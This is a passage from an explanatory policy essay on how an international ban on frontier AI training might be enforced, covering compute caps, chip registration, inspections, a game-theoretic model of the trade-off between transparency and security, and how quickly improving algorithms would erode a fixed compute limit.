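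The draft limits training to 10<sup>24</sup> operations for new models and 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit for new models. Anyone can download some of these, so authorities could not stop people from using them, but they might stop people from greatly improving them. For a run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a developer would have to show officials all its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began.

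Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a broken chip would count as working until they had certified its destruction.

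The limit of 16 fits the training rules. The draft estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could run experiments, but would need years to break the main rule.

People could keep using existing AI under a ban. Inspectors would use cameras and power meters to check that registered chips were running existing models, not training new ones. Chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

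A cap on computation would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable systems with less of it. The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, so monitoring researchers in the present industry may be feasible. It would be much harder to find a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

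Under the draft, a government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving both countries free to rely on satellites and spies, and by promising whistleblowers asylum. If a country refused an inspection, other governments would also have reason to suspect it was hiding something.

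Members would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans against violators. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. These measures would apply even to countries that never signed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters when it left.

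Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its bombs despite sanctions. A threat of air strikes might deter a small country from leaving an AI agreement and building what it bans. The threat would be much less believable against China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons. The agreement would therefore last only as long as both countries wanted it to.

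### Aguirre's caps on training and speed

The limits on training computation and running speed that Aguirre proposed in 2024 would need lighter enforcement. He includes speed because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works far faster than they do. He leaves the exact limits open, but his examples use 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training, about what GPT-4 needed, and 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for running. That training cap is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty.

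His plan starts with the American government asking companies to stop all training above the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register any run larger than a hundredth of the cap. Large clusters would also need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing, much as Apple can lock a stolen phone. Other chip-making countries would then join, and eventually a United Nations agency would receive the same reports and could also refuse permission.

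The custodian would see how much computing a cluster did but not the data or the model, so this arrangement would be far less intrusive than having foreign inspectors in the building. It depends on locks that owners cannot break. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get round today's mechanisms, and expect secure ones to take another two to five years to develop. Their caution seems right for an agreement between rivals, because a government with its own chip engineers has both the means and the motive to break a lock that a company might leave alone for fear of prosecution.

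Aguirre does not propose to restrict research, and he admits that further research could make his cap obsolete. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved as fast, he writes, a fixed cap would not be useful for very long. His agency could lower the cap, but faster chips would also bring a growing number of ordinary machines under the rules. He expects that in about a decade a top gaming card might reach the speed limit by itself.

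### What inspectors might learn

Rival states rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so could save them enormous sums. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help their own government attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Sometimes satellites and spies are enough, and the two can make a deal without inspections. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, such a deal is possible if

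[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheating state gains once armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its incentive to cheat.

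Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The deal then holds only if τ, the chance of catching an attempt to cheat, is at least 44%. If satellites and spies would catch only 20% of attempts, the deal fails. Inspectors might raise the figure to 60%, which would deter cheating. But if they also learned exactly where to aim missiles, the inspected state might prefer no deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on building the largest warships worked better because spies could check compliance. During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to inspections only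 in the rare cases where they thought the risk was fairly small.

A large AI data centre, like a missile silo, is easy to see from outside, but inspecting it could expose sensitive information because the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency on the same day. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an inspector checking chip counts, network traffic and workloads might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

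Daley has in mind an agreement that lets states continue large training runs that they declare. Under a ban, a company's training methods would lose much of their commercial value, because nobody could legally use them on a large scale. They would still be useful to a country that planned to break the ban, and military secrets would matter as much as before.

His remedy, which he calls "filterability", is monitoring equipment that would reveal whether a state was complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check what the inspectors had recorded. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. The draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach, since its technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing. That would help each government trust the findings, but it would also make the espionage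 problem worse. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive military sites, though those are also where a rival would most suspect cheating.

Barnett notes that a state could switch its AI chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This would prove compliance while revealing very little. It is the most private form of inspection but also the most expensive, because the state would lose everything the chips could earn by running existing models.

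Better technology will not necessarily remove the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains that small satellites and AI can make an agreement easier to monitor, but that states are less willing to accept an agreement if the monitoring also helps espionage. Daley warns that a later AI system could combine records that might look harmless today, such as a log of when a laboratory's chips were busy, with satellite images and hiring data to work out when the laboratory's next model was due.

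Governments have to decide how much doubt about compliance they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Partly because of that gap, the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. But rivals can evidently accept foreign inspectors when they want an agreement badly enough, since the START treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

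### Why a ban would weaken with time

#### Chips spread

American export controls give some idea of how well authorities can track AI chips. Because so few companies make the best chips, the government can block most official sales. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, and foreign companies could rent chips abroad instead of importing them. The November 2026 restrictions cover rented chips too for this reason. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check what a declared cluster was doing regardless of who was using it, which should address renting but not smuggling.

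A worldwide ban would need much better tracking than export controls do. If the world had chips equal to 20 million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would equal 200,000 H100s, more than enough to train a leading model. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

An offender might not need a large building. Companies and smaller groups are publishing ways to train one model across many distant sites. If 1,000 secret clusters of 16 H100s could work together without losing efficiency, they would perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about two years. The chips would have cost around $500 million in 2025, which many governments could afford. The draft treats linked clusters as one, so such a network would be illegal, but someone would still have to detect the link.

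#### Models are easy to copy

The files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett points out that a country that deleted a dangerous model would have no reliable way to prove it. Authorities would then have to watch every cluster able to run the model, and running it might take only a few chips. This is the strongest practical reason to put a ban in place before the first dangerous model exists.

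#### Existing models keep getting more useful

The draft lets people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement needs revisiting because, by August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Models can also solve harder problems without new training when their owners let them work for longer. A ban adopted now might therefore have to control how people use existing models, which Barnett considers substantially harder than controlling training.

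### How fast a compute limit would wear out

As methods improve, a forbidden result eventually fits under a fixed compute limit. The time this takes, in years, is

(h / 12) × log<sub>2</sub>(C / L)

where C is the computation the result needs today, L is the limit, and h is the number of months in which the requirement halves.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Suppose a ban sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a dangerous system would need 10<sup>27</sup> with today's methods. The requirement would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach the limit. That is about ten halvings, which would take about seven years at 8.4 months each.

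The table also gives the time for a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The largest training runs have probably already passed that size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Pace of research | Months per halving | Years until 10<sup>26</sup> fits under 10<sup>24</sup> | Years until 10<sup>27</sup> fits under 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast end of the estimate | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
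| Central estimate | 8.4 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Slow end of the estimate | 14.3 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| Half the central pace | 16.8 | 9.3 | 14 |
| A tenth of the central pace | 84 | 47 | 70 |

Slowing research helps far more than lowering the limit. A limit ten times stricter would add only about 2.3 years of protection at the central pace, whereas cutting the pace to a tenth would add 63. Each year the ban is delayed while research runs at full speed therefore removes ten years of the protection that slower research would have given.

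A ban would probably slow research considerably, because investors would have little reason to fund it. The cap on computation might slow it further. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements matter much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put a decade's efficiency gain at 22,000-fold, but the gain may be only about 20-fold for runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations. Researchers confined to small runs would therefore benefit less from each other's ideas. However, the draft's ceiling is 100 million times higher than 10<sup>16</sup> operations, so the effect could be much weaker there.

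If existing AI systems secretly did enough of the research to double the pace of progress, the seven years would shrink to three and a half. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take roughly two years. An invention like that could leave inspectors almost no time to react.

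Authorities could keep lowering the limits as methods improved, and both the draft treaty and Aguirre's plan allow for this. But if efficiency tripled every year, the largest cluster that people could own without monitoring would have to shrink by two-thirds every year, from 16 H100s to less than one in about two and a half years. Some years later, inspectors would have to monitor home computers too.

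### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Some critics think enforcement would inevitably go that far. The AI researcher Nora Belrose worries that the global government needed to maintain an indefinite ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, who is not the Barnett cited above, thinks an indefinite pause would probably fail without a worldwide police state. Such critics expect that research would move to countries with weaker rules and that better methods would eventually make AGI possible on a personal computer.

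Heninger replies that ordinary institutions have already held back technologies such as nuclear power for about 50 years. He doubts that research would simply move abroad. Advanced research needs money, skilled people and stable laws. Few places have these, and a country that ignores international rules does not usually attract them. He also expects progress to slow dramatically once investors and researchers turn to other industries.

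The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to Heninger, Matthew Barnett has argued that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause, but that a 1,000-year pause would require something more drastic. Heninger agrees that there is little historical evidence about a period that long. But he doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

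Whether a ban could be enforced over the next few decades depends mostly on how much research slows. If research slowed to a tenth of its recent pace, the compute limit in the example would last about 70 years, and inspectors could concentrate on data centres. The limit would last only seven years if research didn't slow, and the critics would soon be right. Heninger expects a dramatic slowdown, which is reasonable if AI loses its investors, but less so if governments fund secret projects or existing models can do the research.

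Much of the enforcement would resemble inspections that people already accept. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. Few people would call that a police state, and inspecting a few hundred large data centres would not be very different.

The restrictions on research would be much harder for a free society to accept. The draft treaty would forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American law provides a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen discovers it. The courts have still not settled whether this violates the right to free speech. The government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979,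 but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They answer that the alternative is worse, because a controllable superintelligence might put between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That argument is serious if superintelligence would otherwise come soon, but weak if it is a century away. They do not want to monitor home computers, calling this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If home computers could train a superintelligence before anyone had made the technology safe, governments would have to choose between searching homes and letting the ban fail.
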